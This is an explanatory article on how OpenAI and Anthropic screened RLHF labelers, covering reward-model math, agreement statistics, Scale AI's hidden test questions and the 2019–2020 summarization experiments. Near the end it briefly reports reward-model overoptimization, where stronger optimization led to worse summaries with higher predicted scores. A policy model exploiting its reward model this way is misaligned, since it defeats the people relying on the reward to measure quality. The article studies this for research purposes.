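# Screening labelers by agreement with researchers or trusting crowdworkers' judgment: OpenAI's and Anthropic's early RLHF data

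## Preference labels and what agreement measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. Companies pay people, called labelers, to make those choices, and the finished model's behavior depends partly on their preferences. Between 2020 and 2022, two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, collected some of the best-known early data of this kind, but they differed on whose choices to use.

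Preference data consists of comparisons, each a labeler's judgment of which of two outputs is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why labelers disagree, gives an example in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. A labeler could reasonably choose either answer, and the choice alone doesn't record the reason for it.

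### From a click to a trained model

To make use of thousands of clicks, developers train a second network, the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model). It takes a prompt x and an answer y as input and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

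P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the clicks in the dataset become as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing this quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss for OpenAI's work on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) also used it, for OpenAI's instruction-following model, InstructGPT.

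If the reward model already scores A two points above B, a click on A adds a loss of 0.13 and hardly changes the scores. A click on B adds 2.13 and changes them about seven times as much, so a mistake on an easy pair has more effect than a correct answer. Over many clicks on one pair, these changes balance out. If 70 labelers in 100 choose A, the loss is lowest when A leads by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The same idea extends to more than two outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four, and the model gave each option a probability proportional to e^r.

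The language model then produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty serves partly to keep answers from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on.

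At this stage the reward model scores answers in place of the labelers. If they tended to choose longer answers, it scores longer answers higher, and the language model learns to write longer ones whether or not anyone wanted that. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that a similar effect was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, so labelers may have favored hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to score them higher. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen that when the same pool of labelers grades the finished model, a good grade shows that the model fits those labelers' judgments, but not whether the judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

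### Three agreement rates

One way to check preference labels is to give the same comparison to more than one person and count how often they pick the same output. Labeler–labeler agreement compares two labelers, researcher–researcher agreement compares two researchers, and researcher–labeler agreement compares a researcher with a labeler.

Agreement rates among labelers, among researchers, and between the two groups can differ. For example, researchers might want accurate summaries, while labelers who are short of time choose whichever summary reads more smoothly. The labelers might agree with one another on nine pairs in ten, and the researchers might do the same among themselves, but a labeler and a researcher might agree on only six in ten. Anyone who looked only at agreement among labelers would think the data excellent, and the reward model would learn to favor smoothness. If all three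 rates were six in ten, the task would be the more likely problem, since even the researchers who defined a good summary could not apply their definition consistently.

Researcher–researcher agreement is therefore a useful yardstick for the researcher–labeler rate. But labelers can agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other, even if the count is correct. If each researcher independently has an 80% chance of picking the output that most researchers would pick in every two-way comparison, two researchers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A labeler who always picks the majority's choice will match any one researcher 80% of the time.

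All of these agreement rates come from samples. In both the summarization work and InstructGPT, OpenAI bought only one label for most comparisons, because additional labels cost money and slow down collection. Labels from researchers are even rarer.

### Options, ties and hard pairs

A raw percentage means little without the number of options behind it. Someone who guesses between two outputs will match a colleague half the time; with four outputs, a quarter of the time. Chance-corrected agreement puts both on one scale. With A for raw agreement and k for the number of options, it is

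(A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Take two invented labs. The first shows its labelers two answers at a time and reports 70% agreement; the second shows four and reports 55%. The first figure corrects to (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 and the second to (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. The fifteen-point gap was entirely a matter of how many answers were on the screen. The formula does assume that a guesser is equally likely to land on any option. That is fair enough when the lab shuffles the answers, and less so when one option is a "tie" button that people seldom press.

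Ties are a bigger problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots. On the chatbots' first replies, two people agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict, and 81% when tied votes were excluded. Correcting for chance, with k = 3 and k = 2, gives about 0.45 and 0.62, so the gap remains. This is probably because excluding ties also excludes the pairs that people found hardest to tell apart.

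A more generous convention counts a tie as a match with any verdict. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used two language models as judges, and this change alone raised their agreement on one set of comparisons from 30.5% to 86.5%. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues excluded a comparison from the agreement count if either the labeler or the researcher was indifferent. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues kept a comparison in the dataset only if the labeler's preference was stronger than the weakest setting on the scale (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Both rules should make agreement look higher than it would with ties included.

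Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge, and no formula corrects for this. When Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of people, agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, even though the judges stayed the same. Pairs in RLHF data tend to be hard because the two outputs often come from one model and resemble each other. Ziegler and colleagues observed that such pairs have no unambiguous right answer, and that even labelers who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent will often disagree about them. Bai and colleagues expected the best answers to become harder to identify as the models improved. Agreement could therefore fall during a project even if the labelers worked exactly as before.

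Agreement depends on the prompt as well as the answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, which counts against methods that assume one error rate for a whole dataset. Two agreement rates are comparable only if they were measured on similarly difficult material.

### Random error and lasting taste

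Label noise means labels that differ from what the same population would choose on reflection. For example, a tired labeler might click on the worse answer but choose differently on a second, careful look. A labeler who finds 356 words about necklaces tiresome will probably find them tiresome next week too, so a label reflecting that preference is probably not noise.

Repeated labeling can, in principle, separate noise from differences in taste. If each label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right about 90% of the time, so collecting more labels reduces the noise. It doesn't remove disagreements over taste, because the same person gives the same label when asked again, and asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of how they are divided.

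The standard formula for reward models does not make this distinction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) derives it by assuming that every option has a fixed value, which the labeler perceives with random error before picking the option that seems best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the logistic formula above. One refinement multiplies the values by a coefficient for each labeler's precision, which is high for a careful person and near zero for someone who clicks at random. Another assumes that labelers answer at random a tenth of the time. All these versions assume that labelers want the same thing and make errors to varying degrees, so a labeler with unusual tastes looks like a careless one.

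Most disagreement between labelers may reflect taste rather than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets in which several labelers had judged every pair, and sorted samples of the disputed pairs by apparent cause. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs themselves, so the result doesn't prove that the same labelers would choose the same way twice. Their result on reward models is more troubling. The loss ought to pull the two scores together on an evenly split pair, but even after training on every individual label, reward models favored one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

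*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelers can disagree for reasons other than taste and error. They may have no preference and click only because the task requires it, or they may form one on the spot from whatever catches their eye. They may also understand the question differently; for example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive. Asking the same question twice will reveal labelers with no preference, because their answers vary, but not those who read "helpful" differently, because each answers consistently. The remedy for that is a better question. The paper grants that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably do measure stable preferences, and that disagreement in those cases is mostly random error.

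This matters for agreement-based screening, which keeps or drops labelers according to their researcher–labeler agreement on a test set. For example, two labelers might each match the researchers on 80 of 100 test pairs. Xavier mislabels 20 pairs at random. Yasmin makes no mistakes, but on 20 pairs she prefers a short answer where the researchers prefer a long one. A pass mark of 85 removes them both. Removing Xavier helps a little, since evenly scattered errors mostly make the scores less distinct and seldom reverse them. Yasmin's disagreements all favor short answers, so a workforce of labelers like her would produce a model that writes short answers.

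Whether that would be a fault depends on what the labels are for. Researchers who have already decided what a good answer is can fairly say that Yasmin is doing a different task. But if the aim is to find out what people prefer, her preferences are part of what the researchers are trying to measure, and dropping her leaves a group of labelers who agree with each other more than the public does.

OpenAI leaned towards screening labelers by their agreement with researchers. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues again used agreement with researchers as one of their selection criteria.

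Anthropic's paper followed in April 2022. Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers from open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and selected them by spot-checking how well they wrote rather than how they labeled. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

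## 2019: labelers who disagreed with the researchers

OpenAI's screening grew out of a project in which another company chose and checked the labelers. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used people's choices to retrain GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from the discussion site Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label users put on short summaries of their own posts.

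Labelers picked from four outputs rather than two, which made better use of their time because reading the text is much of the work. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model changed. When most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, labelers could also pass the checks with a simple strategy.

In the style tasks, labelers preferred the model retrained with 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. The summarization model was trained with 60,000 comparisons and mostly copied sentences from the text. OpenAI conceded in its post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the training had matched the labelers' preferences, which were not always the researchers' own.

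### Quality control at a distance

For the main summarization runs, the researchers collected labels online, while the model was training. A reward model trained only on the original model's outputs may score text inaccurately once the language model starts to write differently. So the researchers kept sampling from the current model, sent the samples out for labeling, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

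Scale AI, the data-labeling company that supplied the labelers, therefore had to return each answer within about 30 minutes, at roughly 5,000 answers an hour. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, published that November, this ruled out two of its usual safeguards. Normally several people worked on each task, and the company held finished batches back until it knew more about who had done them. For OpenAI, one person's answer went straight to the customer. What remained was a system of hidden test questions:

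1. OpenAI supplied short instructions and a set of comparisons that its researchers had labeled themselves, about 100 in all. Scale AI taught the task to a small group of labelers it already trusted.
2. Several of these trusted labelers answered the same questions, all built from the original model's outputs. Where almost everyone picked the same option, the question became a benchmark, with that option as the correct answer.
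3. Scale AI mixed the benchmarks into the work of a much larger group of freelancers, without marking them.
4. Software kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and served more benchmarks when it detected a possible dip.
5. Freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks lost access to the work. Staff audited people near the cut-off, in case the system was dropping good labelers or keeping poor ones.
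6. Once a day, workers relabeled a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, and an alert went out if the results were too low.

This already screened labelers by agreement, since freelancers kept the work by matching the choices other people had made on a test set. But most of those people were Scale AI's trusted labelers, and the researchers' own labels served as an occasional check. Scale AI didn't show its customers how many labels it had thrown away.

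The benchmarks were also biased towards easy questions, because hard ones seldom produce a consensus. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to remove cheats and unqualified workers while leaving honest labelers free to express a preference. A labeler could therefore pass every benchmark and still disagree with OpenAI's researchers on all the close calls. If the trusted labelers shared a habit that the researchers disliked, the benchmarks could even have enforced it.

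In the description task, the most vivid continuation was usually the longest, so freelancers could pass by picking the longest option without reading. Scale AI noticed this shortcut when an audit showed quality falling and people began spending less time on each question. It added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong. The company said the shortcut would have paid far more than honest work, which suggests that earnings depended on the number of questions answered.

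For summaries, the hidden tests also looked less and less like the real questions as training went on, because they came from the original model. By the end, freelancers were mostly choosing among copied sentences, which the tests rarely contained. And because the researchers collected labels during training, some of a poor labeler's answers might already have trained the reward model by the time the system identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered drops in quality only after a run had finished.

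The labelers also had no way to raise an alarm. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text the labelers rejected. Their instructions told them to reject sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers were asleep. The researchers later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

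### The agreement rates

The researchers measured agreement after the fact on two of the four tasks. For 5% of all questions, they had answers from five different labelers. They sampled 100 of these questions, all on outputs of the original model, and two researchers answered each one. The percentages below come from the researchers, and the corrected figures apply the chance-corrected agreement formula with k = 4.

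| Pair compared | Sentiment | Corrected | TL;DR | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but the appendix table gives those as the rates between two labelers. The table is probably right, since it lists all the rates with their margins. The discrepancy matters most for TL;DR, where researcher–labeler agreement is 46% in the main text but 38% in the table.

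On both tasks, two researchers agreed far more often than a researcher and a labeler did, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation. A simple model helps to tell carelessness from a different idea of a good answer. Suppose everyone is looking for the same best option, each person finds it with probability p, and a miss is equally likely to land on any of the other three. The corrected agreement between persons A and B is then a product:

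corrected agreement = c(A) × c(B), where c = (p − 1/4) / (3/4)

The researcher–labeler figure should then be the square root of the product of the other two. For sentiment, that gives √(0.17 × 0.49), or about 0.29, which is a raw rate of 47%. The observed 44% is well within the margin, so these labelers seem to have applied the same standard as the researchers, but less consistently. For TL;DR, the prediction is √(0.28 × 0.48), or about 0.37, which is a raw rate of 52%. The observed rate was 38%, 14 points lower, so the labelers of Reddit summaries seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'.

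This result is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the model assumes that questions easy for researchers are also easy for labelers. The result also can't directly measure the labelers' preference for copying, because the sample contained so little of it. By OpenAI's count, 96.3% of the sentences in the original model's Reddit summaries did not appear in the post.

### What the labelers rewarded

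The next table shows how much copying each kind of training produced. "New" is the share of a summary's sentences that do not appear in the source. For "Accurate", the researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each collection and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Summaries from | New, TL;DR | New, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
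| GPT-2 trained on labelers' choices | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, then trained on labelers' choices | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human writers | 98.9% | 96.7% | not counted | not counted |

Labelers usually preferred the copied sentences to summaries written by people. In comparisons decided by a majority of three labelers, the model trained on 60,000 labeler comparisons beat the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Simply taking the first three sentences of the text did better. It beat the human-written summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and it beat the trained model on 55% and 60%.

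Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. In a few lines of instructions, they told labelers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. For news, they also counted quotations that did not appear word for word in the text as a fault. The instructions did not discourage copying. The original model's summaries were accurate only a fifth of the time, so a conscientious labeler would often have picked a copied sentence as the only safe choice of the four.

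That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied summaries to ones by human writers, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers attributed this preference to haste. Labelers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source, and OpenAI said they were probably following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

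There is less evidence for haste than for accuracy. The researchers inferred the shortcut from the labelers' choices, and they published no accuracy count for the human-written summaries. They labeled outputs themselves throughout the project to see how the models were doing, but they felt uneasy about reporting their own judgments and published only the accuracy counts. So the paper has no figure for how often they would have chosen the human-written summary.

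A later check partly vindicated the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues found that a new workforce, trained by OpenAI, also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating the sentences 6.23 and the summary 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained some of the preference, since the three sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers then looked at the 20 cases, from a sample of 143, in which labelers had most strongly favored the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were website highlights, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

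The complaint about Reddit summaries is better supported, because simple copying did poorly there with the new labelers. But the two results aren't strictly comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed human-written summaries shorter than 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) after finding that the very short ones were usually poor.

### Labelers, instructions, speed or online training

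The 2019 experiment could not establish which part of the process was at fault. Testing the choice of labelers would have required a second group with the same instructions and deadline. Testing the instructions would have required a run that told labelers to penalize copying, and that one extra line might have made a large difference. The experiment didn't vary speed either. The researchers had expected to need online collection, so they used the same fast turnaround even when they gathered all the labels before training.

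The researchers compared online with offline data collection. With 60,000 labels each, the online model won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. But the judges came from the same labeling operation, so its wins may only mean that it had fitted their habits more closely. The comparison was also noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs to find out how much of this result was luck.

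How much GPT-2 copied after learning from labelers' choices depended on the starting model. When it learned from human-written summaries first, it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles. Labelers still preferred the version that skipped this step and copied more, on 80% of posts and 74% of articles. That version was also more accurate, so labelers who cared only about accuracy could have made the same choices as labelers who were looking for copied sentences.

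Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor data had held them back and that online collection had made the data worse. They planned to gather labels in large batches, with more time for checking. They also proposed less ambiguous questions, such as what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about a summary's worst fault and still accept that each has found a real one.

By the following year, OpenAI was attributing more of the problem to the labelers. Its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that these labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought average. In response, OpenAI hired its own contractors and monitored their agreement with researchers. But it changed the instructions, the pay and the deadlines at the same time, so the new project could not isolate the cause either.

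## 2020–2021: labelers selected by agreement in OpenAI's summarization work

In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model that wrote summaries of Reddit posts, in fewer than 48 tokens, that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They considered a summary good if it conveyed the post faithfully to someone who would never read the post itself. They couldn't compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labelers to do it in their place. Since the researchers' judgment defined quality, they could treat a labeler's disagreement with them as a mistake and use agreement to decide whom to keep.

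### Training, testing and dismissing labelers

The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They also hired a few labelers to do the task and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger workforce. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with the more important ones nearer the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another. The researchers told labelers they would learn to make these tradeoffs through practice and feedback.

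Candidates came from the freelancing platform Upwork and from two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. They started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, candidates immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with them. They didn't publish the minimum or how many people failed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the screening was. Because candidates received feedback during training, those who passed may have only learned the researchers' preferences.

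Speed still mattered, but OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, which removed much of the incentive to rush that Scale AI had seen among its freelancers in 2019.

The labelers worked on a website OpenAI had built for the purpose. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

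Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could calculate how often labelers agreed with each other. They considered these rates a crude measure of quality and showed labelers examples of disagreements to help them improve. Occasionally the researchers did the task themselves and measured how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions and argue about difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes went through disagreements with a labeler on a video call. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the lowest-performing ones.

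The researchers also calculated a confidence threshold for each labeler, the point on the scale above which they expected that person's labels to match their own 80% of the time on average. Someone who marked strong preferences freely would need a higher threshold than someone more cautious. The researchers used these thresholds to choose between reward models, not to decide which labels to train on. They trained three to ten versions of a reward model from different random starting points, tested each only on labels above the thresholds, and kept the best. Their own preferences therefore affected both the choice of labelers and the choice of reward model.

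Labelers' standards might also drift as they gained experience or as new people joined. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between a human-written summary and one from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. If labelers began to choose one of the two more often, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they chose each one stayed roughly constant. This check couldn't detect a bias that labelers had from the start.

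Twenty-one labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. The survey covered only people who had passed the screening, so it can't show whether the screening favored any group.

### How often labelers and researchers agreed

The researchers published several agreement rates, each from a different sample. The corrected figures in the table below use the chance-corrected agreement formula with k = 2. "One model" means pairs of summaries from a single supervised baseline with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

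| Pair compared | Comparisons | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | One model | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | One model | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | One model | 69 ± 2% | 0.37 |
| A researcher and a labeler | Training data (estimate) | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| A researcher and a labeler | Main evaluation | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
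| Two labelers | Main evaluation | 73 ± 2% | 0.46 |

The researchers used the 77% as their main figure. They measured it on pairs from one model because they had labeled more of those than of any other kind. The 73% for the training data is a better guide to what the reward model learned from. It is an average over all labelers, weighted by how much work each did.

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues compare the 77% with the 38% and 46% from 2019, when labelers had four options rather than two. After correction for chance, agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement between researchers hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. The questions were apparently about as hard for the researchers as before, so most of the improvement probably came from the labelers. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figures come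 from only 100 questions and the 2020 figures leave out ties.

The four-point gap between 77% and 73% is within the margins of error, so it doesn't show that labelers were better judges than the researchers. The square-root rule that exposed a mismatch in the 2019 data can also be used to check whether these labelers had a standard of their own. If labelers and researchers share a standard, the agreement rates for two researchers and for two labelers predict that a researcher and a labeler will agree about 71% of the time. The observed rate in 2020 was about six points above that prediction, whereas the 2019 rate for Reddit summaries was 14 points below its prediction. A shared standard can't explain a rate above the prediction, so the likely reason is chance or some difference between the samples, but nothing in these figures suggests that labelers and researchers wanted different things.

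Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model after training with feedback, and the easiest were between a human-written summary and one from the supervised baseline. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest.

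Careful readers can disagree, as seven labelers did when comparing two summaries of one post. In the post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. Four labelers chose the first summary, which mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. The researchers considered it inaccurate because she never explicitly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Three chose the second, which says that she will probably cry and offend her mother-in-law. That summary is accurate but misses most of the post.

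The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons with one another. Some of that rise probably came from pointing out details the other person had missed. But people also persuade each other in discussion, so the 95% doesn't prove that each comparison had a right answer everyone would have found alone with enough care. The same caution applies to the labelers, who had a chat room and regular feedback.

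Taking a majority vote also raised agreement with the researchers. On training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, a single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. On the pairs from one model, majorities of three or more labelers matched a researcher 84 ± 3% of the time. The improvement from voting suggests that at least some of the disagreement with researchers was random error.

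Labelers agreed less often as the summaries improved. Two labelers agreed 71 ± 3% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but only 60 ± 6% of the time on pairs from the model of the same size trained with feedback. The labelers and the procedure were much the same, so the likely reason is that both summaries in a pair were now decent and differed only slightly.

### Removing labels after the fact

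The researchers also tried to improve the data by removing some of the labels they had collected, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. In one test, they used the confidence thresholds to drop the labels each person had been less sure about. These labels were less useful than the confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. In another test, they left out the workers who agreed with the researchers least often, which didn't help either. They gave no figures for these tests and reported the result in only a few lines of an appendix. Kaufmann and colleagues say that removing low-confidence labels generally did not help, which is milder than the original wording.

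Scattered labeling errors seldom reverse a reward model's scores. Dropping a labeler who picks the better summary only 65% of the time removes more correct choices than errors.

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. By a rough calculation, losing a fifth of the labels at random would lower it by only about a third of a point. If the workers who agreed least with researchers had supplied a fifth of the labels, and those labels had done even modest harm, removing them should have raised accuracy.

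Later work on the same labels suggests another reason for caution about filters. Researchers outside OpenAI trained new reward models on the released comparisons for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). Their 1-billion-parameter model predicted 77% of the labels in one batch and 51% in another, which is no better than guessing. The batches contained summaries from different models, so the second may have had harder comparisons rather than worse labels. If so, a filter that removed unpredictable batches could have removed the hardest comparisons.

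The same researchers were puzzled that a larger reward model did well on labels marked 9 and equally well on labels marked 1, because they took 9 to mean the highest confidence and 1 to mean very low confidence. The model probably did well on both because 1 and 9 were opposite ends of OpenAI's nine-point scale, and each recorded a strong preference for a different summary.

None of this refutes screening labelers before they start, because the workers whose labels the researchers left out had already passed the screening. Even the least proficient of them agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other no more often, so a second filter had little left to remove. The people who might have done real damage, such as those who clicked at random or misunderstood the task, had mostly failed the training or lost their jobs. They never supplied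 many labels, so the effect they would have had on the reward model is unknown.

A lab that turns a candidate away can spend the money on someone else's labels instead of paying for labels it later deletes. In OpenAI's tests, the reward model trained on filtered labels always had less data than the unfiltered one. A fairer test of screening would have replaced the deleted labels with the same number from better labelers.

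Using the reward model's accuracy as the measure has another problem. Accuracy is normally how often the model predicts labelers' choices, and the researchers didn't specify whose choices they used in these tests. If the test labels included some from the workers they had left out, the filtered model had to predict the choices of people it had never learned from. It might then have scored worse even if it matched the researchers' own preferences more closely.

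The result does count against screening labelers more strictly after they have passed. When labelers already agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, OpenAI found no measurable benefit from dropping those who agreed least.

### What the models achieved

The labelers preferred summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still. Its summaries tended to be long, which the labelers liked, but even after a correction for length, the labelers preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They gave 45% of its summaries a perfect score of seven, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. It also summarized news articles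 well, though OpenAI had trained it with feedback only on Reddit posts.

These scores are lower than in 2019, when labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the summaries got worse, because the 2019 labelers had rewarded copied sentences and many of the human-written summaries in that comparison were very short.

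Some evidence suggests that the new labelers' judgments were closer to the researchers' own. On pairs of summaries from one model, the larger reward model picked the same summary as a researcher 78 ± 4% of the time, about as often as a labeler did. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the researchers only 56% of the time. The reward model also scored the human-written summary higher than the first three sentences of a Reddit post in 56% of cases, whereas the labelers of 2019 had preferred the three sentences 97% of the time.

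The reward model made its own errors even with good labels. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then showed both versions to other people and to the reward model. When the edit had made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% of the time, so the reward model favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. The researchers also trained models to optimize more and more strongly for the reward model's score. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimization they liked them less, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

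It is impossible to say how much of the progress since 2019 came from the labelers. The amount of data can't explain it, since the researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons and the main 2019 models had used 60,000 labels each. But nearly everything else had changed. The models were much larger. Labelers compared two summaries instead of four, and they worked through large batches between training runs rather than during them. The researchers also changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In particular, they used a separate network to estimate how much reward the language model could expect, and this clearly improved training in their tests.

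In OpenAI's own measurements, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, a larger gain than from doubling the number of labels. For copying, the new starting point may have mattered even more than model size. OpenAI trained the language model on human-written summaries before training it on labelers' choices. A 2019 model trained in the same order copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts, even with the old labelers. OpenAI might therefore have eliminated most of the copying without changing its workforce. It didn't also train the new models on labels from unscreened workers, so the effects can't be separated.

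The training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time and much of the researchers' own, so the researchers could not also collect an equally large set of carefully written summaries for comparison. They also warned against extending their approach to every task. They argued that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that people may disagree about the right behavior in more complex tasks. For those tasks, they thought it was probably inappropriate to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard, and they wanted labs to hire labelers from the groups that a model would affect.

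### The same approach on books and web research

OpenAI used much of the same procedure and many of the same labelers for longer texts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize novels in stages. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, until it had covered the whole book. Labelers could judge each stage without reading everything that came before. Of the 42 labelers the researchers thanked by name, 18 had also worked on the Reddit project. After a labeler finished a task, a second labeler often gave detailed feedback, and the first could reply.

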